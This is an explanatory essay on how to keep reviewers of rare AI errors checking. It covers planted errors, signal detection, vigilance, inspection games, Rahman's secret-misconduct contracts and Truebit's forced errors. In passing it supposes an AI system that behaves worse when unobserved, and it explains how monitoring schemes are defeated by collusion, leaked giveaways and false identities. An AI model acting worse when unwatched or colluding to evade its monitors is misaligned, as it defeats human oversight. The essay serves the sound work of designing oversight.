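# Planted errors and audit incentives for reviewers of highly reliable AI

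## Why checkers miss errors that are rare

A planted error is a mistake that someone deliberately puts into a body of work to test, train or reward whoever checks it. Airport security agencies add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Some designers of blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers keep and check together) have proposed that participants occasionally submit wrong answers on purpose, and researchers have proposed similar schemes for the output of AI systems. These schemes all respond to the tendency of overseers (people or programs that check another's output and can reject or correct it) to check less well as errors become rarer. Planting errors is worthwhile mainly if overseers then catch more of the real ones, which they may not do even if they catch the planted ones.

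Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects short financial briefs from an AI system that gets one brief in 10,000 wrong. The reviewer may miss an error because checking takes more effort than it is worth to them, because after months of finding nothing they have stopped noticing errors or want overwhelming evidence before objecting, or because there are more briefs than anyone can read. These failures look alike from outside, but they need different remedies. A bonus doesn't help a reviewer who has run out of hours, and a second reviewer helps little if neither has a reason to look.

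### When checking pays

For a self-interested reviewer, a check is worth making only if

error rate × chance of detection × loss the checker bears > cost of the check.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of how much time AI assistance really saves, works with a loss of 600 minutes for an error that gets through and that someone has to unwind later. Suppose that a check takes 27 minutes and never fails. It then breaks even at an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. If the check finds only 80% of the errors present, the break-even rate rises to 5.6%. At one error in 10,000, even the perfect check saves an average of 0.06 minutes, under four seconds, for 27 minutes of work. An escaped error would have to cost 270,000 minutes, more than two years of full-time labour, before checking every brief made sense. (The rule treats a check as all or nothing; Lijo's fuller model lets the reviewer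 choose how long to look.)

Some errors do cause losses that large. But the rule includes only the loss that falls on the checker, and as Lijo points out, someone else often bears the loss from a missed error. If the reviewer bears a tenth of the 600 minutes, the break-even rate rises to 45%. With a system that errs in 20% of its briefs, each check would save the organisation 120 minutes on average but the reviewer only 12, which is less time than the check takes, so the reviewer skips it.

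Reviewers also don't know the error rate in advance. Lijo applies a standard result for showing with 95% confidence that errors are no more common than a given rate. The number of clean audits needed is about three divided by that rate. For a rate of one in 10,000, a reviewer would have to check about 30,000 briefs and find no errors, and a reviewer who stops earlier is taking the rate on trust.

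Now suppose the reviewer bears no loss but earns a bonus for each error found. The bonus replaces the loss in the rule, so at one error in 10,000 it must exceed 10,000 times the cost of a check. Any given bonus is too small if errors are rare enough, and a self-interested reviewer then won't check and lets errors through, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

The term comes from Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015), who wrote about cryptocurrency miners, the computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to a blockchain. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) explains that miners on the Ethereum blockchain earned a reward for solving a puzzle first and nothing for checking other people's transactions. Checking delayed their work on the puzzle. But a miner who skipped it and built on an invalid block could lose the reward if others checked and discarded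 that block. Each miner's best choice therefore depended on what the others were doing.

*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) states the dilemma as a theorem. If a checker can report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking has a cost, then no payment scheme has a stable outcome in which the party doing the work is always honest and the checker always checks. When the work is certain to be honest, a checker who reports "success" without looking receives the same payment and saves the cost of checking. Checking therefore stops, which makes cheating attractive. Penalties for approving bad work can reduce the rate of cheating but cannot bring it to zero, because without cheating no checker is ever penalized.

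This argument concerns a party that chooses whether to cheat. An AI system that errs through lack of skill will not err more often when its reviewer stops checking, so the harm is limited to errors it would have made anyway. The argument applies in full to a system that might behave worse when unobserved.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Even a reviewer who looks for errors has to decide how much evidence is enough to flag an item. Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory. Flagging an item that contains an error is a hit, and passing it is a miss; flagging a clean item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes the two quantities that produce these outcomes, sensitivity and the criterion. The evidence that something is wrong varies from item to item, so some clean items look odd and some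 faulty ones look fine. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence from faulty items and the average from clean ones, in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an item. Higher sensitivity can reduce both misses and false alarms, but moving the criterion reduces one only by increasing the other.

Where should the criterion lie? Write p for prevalence, the share of checked items that contain a target (here, an error). Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the answer for an ideal observer, who flags an item when the evidence is more probable for a faulty item than for a clean one by a factor of at least

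(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

On the evidence scale, the criterion is the natural logarithm of this factor, divided by d′, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. With d′ = 2, the average clean item lies at −1 and the average faulty item at +1. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the factor at 50% prevalence is 1, so the criterion is 0 and the checker misses about 16% of faulty items. At 1% prevalence the factor is 99, so the criterion rises to about 2.3, well above the average faulty item, and the checker misses about 90% of faulty items.

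| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Factor required | Errors missed | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9,999 | over 99.9% | practically none |

Missing 90% of the errors minimises total mistakes, so it need not be negligence. In 10,000 items at 1% prevalence, the ideal observer misses about 90 of the 100 errors and raises about 5 false alarms. With the criterion left at zero, the same observer would miss only 16 errors but wrongly flag about 1,570 clean items. If a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, those extra flags become worthwhile, the two parts of the formula cancel, and the miss rate returns to 16%. Missing rare targets can therefore be a correct response to badly set rewards, such as when a manager counts a needless objection and a missed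 error as one mistake each.

For the reviewer of the financial briefs, the corresponding cost ratio is 9,999 to 1, which would produce about 1,900 false alarms to deal with for every real error caught. When errors are this rare, rewards alone help an organisation only a little, and it needs checks with a higher d′.

People do shift in the direction the formula predicts. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* and found a large shift in criterion but no reliable change in sensitivity. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* likens the effect to looking for lions in a city park, where a brief glance around is reasonable.

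Whether better rewards undo the shift is less settled. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, varied both the frequency of targets and the payment for finding them, and higher payments restored detection of the rare ones. But Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, cite experiments in which people did not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs. Koch and Perona attribute earlier disappointing results to researchers taking rewards at face value, when a doubled payment may not feel twice as large. If so, a bonus should reduce misses, but a manager who calculates it from the formula should not expect exactly the miss rate that the formula gives.

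### The vigilance decrement

Attention also fades within a single session. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a clock with a single pointer that made a small jump about once a second. At irregular intervals, for instance 12 times in half an hour, the pointer made a double jump, and the watcher had to press a button. Sessions lasted two hours, and watchers detected fewer of the double jumps after about the first half hour. Researchers now call this decline over time on watch the vigilance decrement.

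Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate the decline in vigilance, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of some 75 years of research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Even highly motivated people made mistakes in the long clock tests, so a lack of motivation was not the whole problem.

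Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported a fall in sensitivity. One proposed reconciliation was that the change in criterion dominates when events come slowly and sensitivity falls more when they come fast, but Klein and Feltmate note recent challenges to the claim about sensitivity. They also suggest a simpler possibility, that the observer may not be looking at all for stretches of a long watch.

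Counting detections alone cannot show whether people miss rare errors because their sensitivity has dropped or because their criterion for reporting an error has become stricter. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain, lower sensitivity reduces hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion reduces both. In many vigilance tasks, false alarms start close to zero and cannot fall much further, so the two causes become indistinguishable. A test that counted only how many planted errors a reviewer found would likewise show a decline without identifying its cause.

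The vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect are easy to confuse because both involve rare targets and rising misses. In the vigilance decrement, misses rise over time while prevalence stays the same. In the low-prevalence effect, observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are frequent, and this can happen without a long watch. A 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, reviewed by Klein and Feltmate, varied both prevalence and time on task. Every two seconds observers saw a row of six disks and had to report when one was slightly larger, which happened on between 2% and 36% of trials. Hits and false alarms both rose with the frequency of targets and tended to fall with time on task. Sensitivity did not change over the session.

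The material also differs. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that targets in vigilance experiments disappear quickly, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A reviewer can likewise take a break from a finished brief and return to it. Watching an AI agent's actions scroll past in real time is more like watching Mackworth's clock.

### Too much to read

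A reviewer with sound incentives and perfect attention can still lack the time to check every brief. At 27 minutes a check, a reviewer can check about 18 briefs in an eight-hour day. If the system produces 1,000 a day, the reviewer sees 1.8% of them and cannot catch more than about 1.8% of the errors. If one brief in 10,000 contains an error, the reviewer would work for more than two years, on average, before seeing one, which makes the problem of expectation worse.

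Automatic filters can choose what people read, but they also create new work. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts who sift through large numbers of software alerts, most of them false positives. Planted errors take up some of reviewers' reading time, but they can reveal how much goes unread, which matters because people read very little of what AI agents do.

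### Three jobs for a planted error

A bonus for finding planted errors might make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. If 5% of the briefs contain a planted error, the reviewer with the perfect 27-minute check finds one in every 20 briefs on average, so a bonus worth more than nine hours' pay covers the cost of checking. If only real errors earned a bonus, it would have to exceed 4,500 hours' pay. Zhao and colleagues accept that planting errors works against mere laziness as long as the expected reward covers the cost of the check. Planted errors must also take as much work to find as real ones, because a reviewer who can spot them by some superficial feature will collect the bonus without reading the briefs.

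Planting errors might make errors more common in what the reviewer sees. If 5% of items contain planted errors, the likelihood ratio that an ideal observer needs before flagging an item falls from 9,999 to about 19, assuming misses and false alarms are equally bad. With d′ = 2, the miss rate falls from nearly 100% to about 68%. This is a considerable improvement but still a poor result, and it carries over to real errors only if the reviewer cannot tell them from planted ones.

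Planting errors might also be a way to measure how often a reviewer misses them. Nobody knows how many real errors a reviewer has missed, but whoever plants 50 errors can count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer misses 15, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a margin of about 13 percentage points either way. It would take half a million briefs to accumulate 50 real errors. The estimate holds for real errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to find.

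One set of planted errors may not serve all of these purposes well. Measuring how a reviewer performs under ordinary conditions requires planting too few errors to change those conditions, which is why researchers described in Scientific American slipped known mammograms into a Boston hospital's workflow at only one or two a week. Raising the reviewer's expectation of errors requires planting many, and then the miss rate on the planted errors no longer shows how the reviewer would do without them.

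## Rahman's contract: testing a monitor with secret, ordered misconduct

In the verifier's dilemma, a checker has no reason to check workers who are always honest, but workers have less reason to stay honest if nobody checks. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as the inspection game. Their standard solution suggests that harsher penalties for cheats may not help. A less obvious remedy is to order some misconduct and pay the checker for noticing it.

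### The inspection game

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the usual version of the inspection game, in which a citizen decides whether to break a rule while an inspector decides whether to look. A citizen who breaks the rule gains g but loses a penalty p if the inspector looks. Inspecting costs the inspector k and earns a reward r if it uncovers a violation. The penalty exceeds the gain, and the reward exceeds the cost.

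Take a gain of $10, a penalty of $50, an inspection cost of $1 and a reward of $20. An inspector who always looked would deter every violation and so have nothing to find. One who never looked would face nothing but violations, and looking would then pay. The game can settle only where each side chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other side indifferent. If citizens break the rule with probability x, an inspection earns 20x − 1 dollars on average, which is zero at x = 5%. If inspectors look with probability y, a violation earns 10 − 50y dollars, which is zero at y = 20%. In general,

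violation rate = k/r and inspection rate = g/p.

If the penalty doubles to $100, the inspection rate falls to 10% but the violation rate stays at 5%, because the inspector's calculation doesn't include the penalty. Halving violations requires doubling the inspector's reward. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

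The result depends on both sides having reached the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations use finite groups of citizens and inspectors who copy better-paid peers. Crime and inspection then fluctuate until chance eliminates one behaviour. Crime is more likely to disappear when penalties are high and, surprisingly, when they barely exceed the gain from crime. It is most likely to survive when penalties are between these levels.

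People may not behave like the model's inspectors either. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran an experiment with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take money intended for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, saw the sanction for taking it and then chose a probability of detection from 25% to 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. When a participant had set the sanction, enforcers chose higher probabilities when the sanction was higher, the opposite of the equilibrium prediction. When a computer drew the sanction at random, its size did not affect their choice. But the experiment does not test the equilibrium directly, because enforcers saw the sanction before choosing and earned no reward for catching anyone.

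The inspection game fits an AI system only if the system behaves worse when a check is less likely. If the system is merely fallible, neither inspections nor penalties change its error rate. At a 1% error rate and the payments above, each inspection costs $1 and earns 20 cents on average, so the inspector never inspects. Even human workers differ in how they respond to monitoring. In a field experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, 2002), many employees cheated when monitoring made it safe, but many others did not respond to the monitoring rate.

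### Ann's till

With either kind of system, the amount of checking depends on how the inspector is paid. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, David Rahman (2012) proposed a contract for monitors whose observations take effort and are visible only to them. His 2010 working version introduces the contract with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. Only Bob knows whether he has counted. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob can make that report without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie or to count.

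The solution is for Ann to take money from the till secretly now and then. On nights when she has taken some, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. On other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Unless Bob counts, he doesn't know which report will earn his wage. (Truebit's forced errors later applied a similar idea to blockchain computation.)

Taken literally, the contract pays Bob nothing for catching a real thief. If a waiter takes money on a night when Ann takes none, Bob loses his wage by accurately reporting the mismatch. He reports it anyway because he cannot tell whether Ann or a waiter took the money, and Ann does so more often. If Ann takes money on 1% of nights and a waiter does so on one night in 10,000, Ann causes about 99% of mismatches.

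So Bob reports real thefts because he mistakes them for planted ones. If he learned to tell them apart, the contract would reward him for keeping quiet about the real ones. To prevent this, Ann would have to investigate mismatches that she didn't cause and pay Bob for those that turn out to be genuine.

### Virtual enforcement

Rahman analyses workers and monitors together through the example of a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday the equivalent of $1, and monitoring costs Robinson the same. If Robinson monitors, he sees whether Friday worked; if he rests, his information is no better than a coin toss. The owner would like Friday always to work and Robinson always to rest, since monitoring produces nothing. But Friday shirks if Robinson never monitors, and if Friday always works, Robinson can report "worked" without looking.

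The owner therefore secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise, and separately asks Robinson to monitor with probability σ. When the owner has asked Robinson to monitor, the payments in dollars are as follows:

- Robinson receives 1/μ for reporting work when the owner ordered work.
- Robinson receives 1/(1 − μ) for reporting shirking when the owner ordered shirking.
- Friday receives 1/σ if the owner ordered work and Robinson reports it.

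All other combinations pay nothing. With μ at 99% and σ at 10%, Robinson gets about $1.01 for a correct "worked" and $100 for a correct "shirked", and Friday gets $10 when a check confirms his work. Monitoring earns Robinson $2 on average and costs him $1, so he nets the same $1 he can expect from making either report without monitoring. Slightly higher payments make monitoring his better choice.

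As μ approaches 100% and σ approaches zero, behaviour approaches constant work with no monitoring. Rahman calls this virtual enforcement, meaning that no contract produces the outcome exactly, but some contract comes within any chosen distance of it. The payments grow without limit as behaviour gets closer to that outcome, so a maximum payment limits how close the owner can get.

Rahman proves a general condition for virtual enforcement, whatever the agents' preferences. Every departure from the desired behaviour must be detectable, meaning it changes the probabilities of the reports in at least some circumstances, even if the owner creates those circumstances only rarely. Departures from monitoring itself need not be detectable. If Robinson finds a shortcut that produces the same reports as monitoring whatever Friday does, the shortcut catches shirking equally well, so the owner has no reason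 to object. This ends the regress in which each monitor needs another monitor.

The condition fails in one variation, where Friday can also play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson. Because Robinson cannot tell the two apart, no payment based on his reports keeps Friday working. Similarly, a bonus cannot make a reviewer catch errors that look like sound work to the reviewer.

The proof also assumes that agents have finitely many choices and care only about average pay. It further assumes that the owner keeps to the contract and can show afterwards what the instruction was. Rahman did not test the contract on people but cites similar practices. For example, police investigators dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. These practices show that organisations plant temptations and errors, but not that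 they pay monitors by Rahman's formula.

### The price of a catch

A simplified example, which leaves out the worker's pay, shows the cost of the monitor's half of such a contract. Checking an item costs the monitor $1 and always reveals whether misconduct occurred. The principal orders misconduct in 1% of items.

Suppose the principal pays the same amount for every report that matches the instruction. A monitor who reports "all fine" without looking is right 99% of the time, so looking raises the chance of payment by only one percentage point. If looking costs $1, the principal must pay $100 for every matching report to make it worthwhile.

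Paying only for catches is much cheaper. A monitor who looks at 100 items spends $100 and makes one catch on average, so a catch must earn at least $100. The principal pays this once in 100 items, or $1 per check on average. If c is the cost of a check and q is the rate of planted misconduct,

break-even reward = c/q.

The same formula gives the nine hours' pay calculated earlier for a 27-minute check when 5% of briefs contain a planted error.

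The reward alone would invite false accusations. A monitor who reported misconduct in every item would catch as much of it as one who looked, and would save the $1. The contract must therefore penalize false accusations. Since 99% of blind accusations are false, the penalty must exceed $1/0.99, or about $1.01, and in general c/(1 − q). A larger reward does not require a larger penalty, because the blind accuser and the careful monitor collect the same rewards.

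| Contract | Correct "fine" | Catch | False accusation | Average pay per honest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay for matching reports | $100 | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Robinson's contract | $1.01 | $100 | 0 | $2 |
| Catches only, with a penalty | 0 | $100 | −$1.01 | $1 |

Robinson's contract needs no penalty, because a false accuser loses the $1.01 paid for correctly reporting "fine". Rahman points out that adding a constant to all payments leaves the incentives unchanged, so a principal can likewise replace a penalty with the loss of a basic fee.

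Reviewers also make mistakes when they look. The reviewer with a sensitivity of d′ = 2 misses 16% of faulty items and flags 16% of clean ones at a neutral criterion. The minimum payments that make looking worthwhile then rise to a reward of about $146 and a penalty of about $1.48. These payments make a miss 99 times as costly to the reviewer as a false alarm, which exactly offsets the 99-to-1 odds against misconduct. An ideal observer would therefore keep the neutral criterion and have no reason to demand overwhelming evidence before flagging an item. However, the principal has to sort through about 19 false alarms for every planted item caught.

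### Collusion

Friday can defeat the contract by telling Robinson what the owner ordered. If the order was to work, Friday can shirk, Robinson can report "worked" without looking, and both receive full pay. Rahman acknowledges that the contracts are vulnerable to collusion and offers partial remedies. Robinson need not believe Friday, and a modified contract gives Friday a reason to mislead him by paying Friday when Robinson mistakes ordered shirking for work. But Robinson could still pay Friday for the information. Rahman argues that a second worker would make collusion-proof payments possible.

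Von Negenborn and Pollrich (2020) later tried to make side deals fail. In *Sweet Lemons*, they have the principal randomise payments and tell only the supervisor the amounts. The worker then cannot be sure how much the supervisor would give up by accepting a bribe, so bargaining breaks down, much as trade can fail in a used-car market when only sellers know which cars are bad. Their proof covers a worker with hidden information, but not one whose effort is hidden. They suggest only that combining their method with Rahman's contract may work.

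*Deterring Bribery with Scotch Hold ’em Poker* (Clausen and Stapenhurst, 2023) considers an inspector who has found evidence that would block a developer's planning permission, which the developer values at 1 million Czech koruna. Paying the inspector slightly over 1 million to report the evidence would deter a bribe. Clausen and Stapenhurst propose a cheaper scheme, which gives the inspector and the developer each a secret random number and keeps a third number hidden from both. If the inspector reports the evidence, the three numbers determine whether the inspector, the developer or neither wins a prize of just over 1 million. Someone with a high number would rather try for the prize than take part in a bribe, so willingness to make a deal suggests a low number. That makes the other party more hopeful of winning and less willing to deal, and the same reasoning repeats until no deal is possible.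 The scheme costs half a million on average, and they prove that no scheme can deter bribes for less. However, it sometimes rewards the developer, and the paper leaves fabricated evidence to future work.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, calls Rahman's method ingenious but vulnerable to corruption between the principal and the worker. The paper examines chains in which each monitor answers to the next. A monitor's reward for reporting misconduct must be at least as large as the penalty the accused would escape, or the two can profit from a cover-up. If a worker would lose $500 and the monitor would earn only $100 for reporting it, hiding the misconduct leaves them $400 better off between them. When investigations can fail and neighbours in the chain can collude, truthful monitoring requires rewards or penalties without an upper limit.

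Planted errors don't need such a chain because the principal already knows the answer, but someone still has to verify an accusation about a real error. Verification is easier when the evidence lasts. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (Strulovici, 2020) contrasts a mathematical proof, which anyone can check again, with an athlete's last blood sample, about which a laboratory can lie without being contradicted. Suitable rewards can support honest reports about the proof but not the sample. An AI system's written brief is like the proof, but an agent's actions are like the sample unless someone records them.

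Ann's version also shows how to keep the secret from the worker. If the principal alters finished work, the worker never learns of the planted error and cannot reveal it. The principal of a merely fallible AI system can use this simpler version, because the system does not need to be told to misbehave.

### Leaks, risk and damage

The secret can also leak by accident. Suppose half the planted items have a giveaway, such as an odd file name, that the monitor notices without examining the work. In the simplified example, these items earn the monitor an average of 50 cents per item for no effort. Examining everything else earns another 50 cents but costs about $1, so the monitor stops examining. The reward has to rise to about $200 to make examination worthwhile again, and no reward is enough if every planted item has a giveaway. A fixed quota causes a similar problem, since a monitor who knows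 that each batch contains one planted item can stop after finding it. Rahman shows that contracts with a margin above break-even can still work after small changes in what agents believe, but that result would not cover a large leak.

Rare, large rewards also make income unpredictable. At a 1% planting rate, a monitor who checks 100 items has a 37% chance of finding no planted items and earning nothing for $100 worth of effort. People who dislike risk would want more than the break-even reward. Rahman leaves risk aversion to other work, including Strausz's *Mediated Contracts and Mechanism Design*, which shows that a more general class of mechanisms from 1982 covers contracts of this kind. The principal can reduce the risk by planting more often. At 10%, the reward falls to $10, and checking 100 items with none planted becomes extremely unlikely.

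More planting also causes more damage from the ordered misconduct. If each instance does $50 of harm, planting in 1% of items costs an average of 50 cents per item, and planting in 10% costs $5. The average bonus is $1 per check in both cases. A principal who considered only these costs would plant as rarely as it could while still being able to afford the reward, but a risk-averse monitor would prefer more frequent planting with smaller rewards.

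Rahman suggests that the owner could avoid the damage by ordering a harmless action, such as changing the colour of Friday's socks. But Robinson could then earn the reward by checking the socks and ignoring the work. A harmless substitute is useful only if the monitor has to examine the work to find it. Ann's missing cash qualifies because it shows up only in the count and she still has the money. A false figure in a draft brief also qualifies if the principal corrects it before anyone relies on it. When an AI agent's output takes effect immediately, as with a payment to a supplier, the principal must be able to reverse the planted mistakes or accept the damage.

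## Truebit: paying checkers to find deliberate errors

Truebit is a system for running large computations on behalf of a blockchain. Its designers had the same problem as Ann, but participants in a public blockchain are anonymous strangers, with no one like her whom they all trust to plant errors, keep them secret and pay for catches. Truebit's protocol does these jobs with random numbers, deposits and a procedure for settling disputes.

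### Programs too large for everyone to check

Ethereum runs smart contracts, which are programs that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Every miner must repeat every step of every contract. Luu and colleagues called such a network a consensus computer. Because of the verifier's dilemma, its answers are reliable only while checking them takes very little work. Ethereum limits the number of steps a contract can take. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) compared the whole network's capacity for processing transactions to a smartphone's.

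They also blamed the verifier's dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's blockchain that temporarily disrupted the network in July 2015. According to Truebit, the 2015 paper that named the dilemma had received a "strong reject" in review, but the reviewers accepted it after the split showed that the problem occurred in practice.

Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed moving large computations off the blockchain. One participant, the solver, runs the program for a customer. A few others, the verifiers, run it again, and the miners get involved only if a verifier objects. Neither a flat fee nor a bounty for rare errors would make verifiers check, so Teutsch and Reitwießner offered a bounty and made sure there would be errors to find. They credit the idea of forced errors to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, and Vlad Zamfir.

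### One task from start to finish

The protocol relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A participant who publishes the hash of a number commits to that number without revealing it.

1. The customer posts a program and pays a fee and a tax. Solvers and verifiers put down deposits. A lottery picks one solver, who has already published the hash of a secret random number.
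2. The solver runs the program and publishes the hashes of two answers, one correct and one incorrect.
3. The network adds its next block. The block's hash and the solver's secret number together determine whether a forced error is due, which happens once in 1,000 tasks on average. If it is due, the solver puts forward the incorrect answer, and otherwise the correct one.
4. Verifiers run the program and compare their result with the solver's. Each then commits to a challenge by publishing the hash of an even number. Verifiers who find nothing wrong can publish the hash of an odd number, so that nobody can tell who is challenging.
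5. After the deadline, verifiers reveal their numbers. If nobody has challenged, the solver reveals the secret number to show that no forced error was due, reveals the answer and collects the fee.
6. If somebody has challenged, the solver also reveals the secret number. When the error was forced, the solver must reveal the other answer, and the challengers win a jackpot. When it was not, the solver and a challenger settle the matter in a dispute game.

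The order of these steps keeps forced errors secret until each party has acted. The customer cannot design a task that will have a forced error, because the block that decides this does not exist yet. The solver commits to both answers before learning which one to show, so it cannot work only on tasks with forced errors. Verifiers must decide whether to challenge before they learn whether the error was forced.

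The customer still receives the correct answer after a forced error, so the error does little damage beyond the delay. If no verifier notices the error, the solver can challenge it and take the whole jackpot, and Teutsch and Reitwießner expect solvers to do this.

Unlike Ann's basic contract, Truebit rewards a verifier who catches a real error with a share of at most half the solver's deposit. Teutsch and Reitwießner regard this payment as incidental, because they expect few real errors and rely on the jackpot to attract verifiers. As in Ann's restaurant, checkers report real errors mainly because they can't tell them from planted ones.

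### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Miners cannot rerun a large program to find out who is right, so the dispute game reduces the disagreement to something they can check. Suppose a program takes a million steps. The solver publishes a summary of the computer's complete state after every 100,000 steps. Each summary is a single hash that lets the solver later prove what any part of the state contained.

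The challenger has run the same program and names the first summary that differs from their own, perhaps the one at step 400,000. The two sides then agree about step 300,000 but not about step 400,000. The solver publishes ten more summaries between those points, and the challenger again names the first that differs. Each round shrinks the disputed stretch to a tenth of its length. After six rounds, both sides agree on the state before a single step but not after it. The miners carry out that step and declare a winner.

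A program 1,000 times as long needs only three more rounds. A solver with a wrong final answer cannot win the dispute, because a record that starts correctly and ends incorrectly must go wrong at some step. Both sides must run the program on exactly the same simulated machine, since a small difference between their versions could make an honest participant lose.

Whoever loses the dispute forfeits their deposit. If a challenger raised a false alarm, half of their deposit goes to the solver and half to the jackpot fund. If the solver loses, the customer gets a refund, the challengers receive their share, and the rest of the solver's deposit goes to the fund.

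*How to verify computation with a rational network* contains an earlier version of the game, and Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum had already published the basic idea. Their version has a customer hire several cloud companies, at least one of which is honest. The game exposes any wrong answer as long as one checker is diligent. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to expect anyone in a large public network to keep checking unpaid, so they used forced errors to attract that one checker.

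### The size of the jackpot

Suppose that running a program costs $1. Checking it also costs $1, because the verifier has to run it again. With one forced error per 1,000 tasks, a verifier must win an average of $1,000 per forced error to break even, by the same formula as Rahman's monitor. But a fixed prize split equally among challengers would reward a verifier for challenging under several names. Truebit therefore reduces the prize as the number of challengers rises, using the formula

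J/2^(k−1),

where J is the jackpot for the task and k is the number of challengers.

Teutsch and Reitwießner's step-by-step protocol pays each challenger the amount given by the formula, but in their analysis of collusion all challengers share that amount. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (Teutsch, Mäkelä and Bakshi, 2019) describes the shared payment.

| Challengers | J needed if each receives J/2^(k−1) | J needed if all share J/2^(k−1) |
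|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $4,000 | $12,000 |

Since solvers can challenge their own forced errors, an outside verifier should expect to be at least the second challenger, so the $1,000 jackpot is too small even for one outside verifier. If the jackpot is $2,000 under the first version, the outside verifier breaks even and the solver collects another $1,000 without doing extra checking.

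A jackpot cannot exceed a third of the fund that pays for it, so a $4,000 jackpot requires a fund of at least $12,000. Jackpots rise in proportion to the work in a task, because otherwise verifiers would check only the easy tasks. The cap on jackpots therefore also limits the size of the programs that Truebit can handle securely.

Customers keep the fund full by paying a verification tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. For a $1 program, the tax would be $5 to $50 on top of the solver's fee. Much of the tax goes to supporting six verifiers per task, the number used in their security analysis. If each verifier needs to earn back $1, the total is $6, or 600%. The rest is a safety margin, partly because verifiers may want extra pay to make up for irregular income. Teutsch and Reitwießner say the right tax rate has to be found at least partly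 by experiment.

### The "Achilles' heel"

Prizes this large attract people who want to win them without checking anything. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors Truebit's "Achilles' heel", and most of the protocol's complications exist to protect that weak point.

Deposits stop the simplest attacks, in which a solver submits nonsense every time and waits for a forced error, or a verifier challenges every answer without checking it. Each deposit must therefore exceed the expected jackpot per task plus the cost of a dispute. With a $1,000 jackpot, the expected jackpot is $1 per task, so someone who challenges blindly loses, on average, more than $999 in deposits for every jackpot won. The deposit works like the penalty for false accusations in the previous section. This reasoning assumes that the attacker only wants the jackpot. Someone who could make a million dollars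 from a false answer on the blockchain would give up a small deposit, and the protocol has no way to measure how much a false answer is worth to anyone.

Letting solvers challenge themselves protects the random draw. Miners could influence the draw by discarding blocks they have found, and a solver who lost money from forced errors might bribe them to do it. Solvers who can challenge themselves profit from forced errors, so they have no reason to offer that bribe. When a forced error is due, a solver might still show the correct answer and then challenge it. Other verifiers would see nothing wrong, so the solver would collect the whole jackpot. To prevent this, the protocol requires the solver to reveal the second answer, which must differ from the first. The program has only one correct output, so if the second answer is right, the first must have been wrong.

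Sina Habibian and Harley Swick found a gap in this defence. A solver could commit to two wrong answers, and verifiers would have no jackpot to win by checking the second. In the revised protocol, verifiers commit to challenging answer A, answer B or both before they know which one the solver has put forward.

False identities are harder to deal with. Under the shared version of the formula, two challengers with a $4,000 jackpot receive $1,000 each. If one of them adds a second identity, the total payout falls from $2,000 to $1,000, of which the cheater collects about $667. This is no longer profitable, but it reduces what others earn. An attacker who challenges one forced error 100 times reduces everybody's prize to almost nothing. If honest verifiers then give up, the attacker can submit a false answer unopposed.

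Teutsch and Reitwießner respond that verifiers should choose tasks at random, so that an attacker cannot steer them away from a particular one. If the tax supports six verifiers per task and the attacker controls at most a sixth of the verifiers' deposits, each task still has an average of five honest verifiers. The chance that no honest verifier picks the attacker's task is less than e^−5, or about 0.7%.

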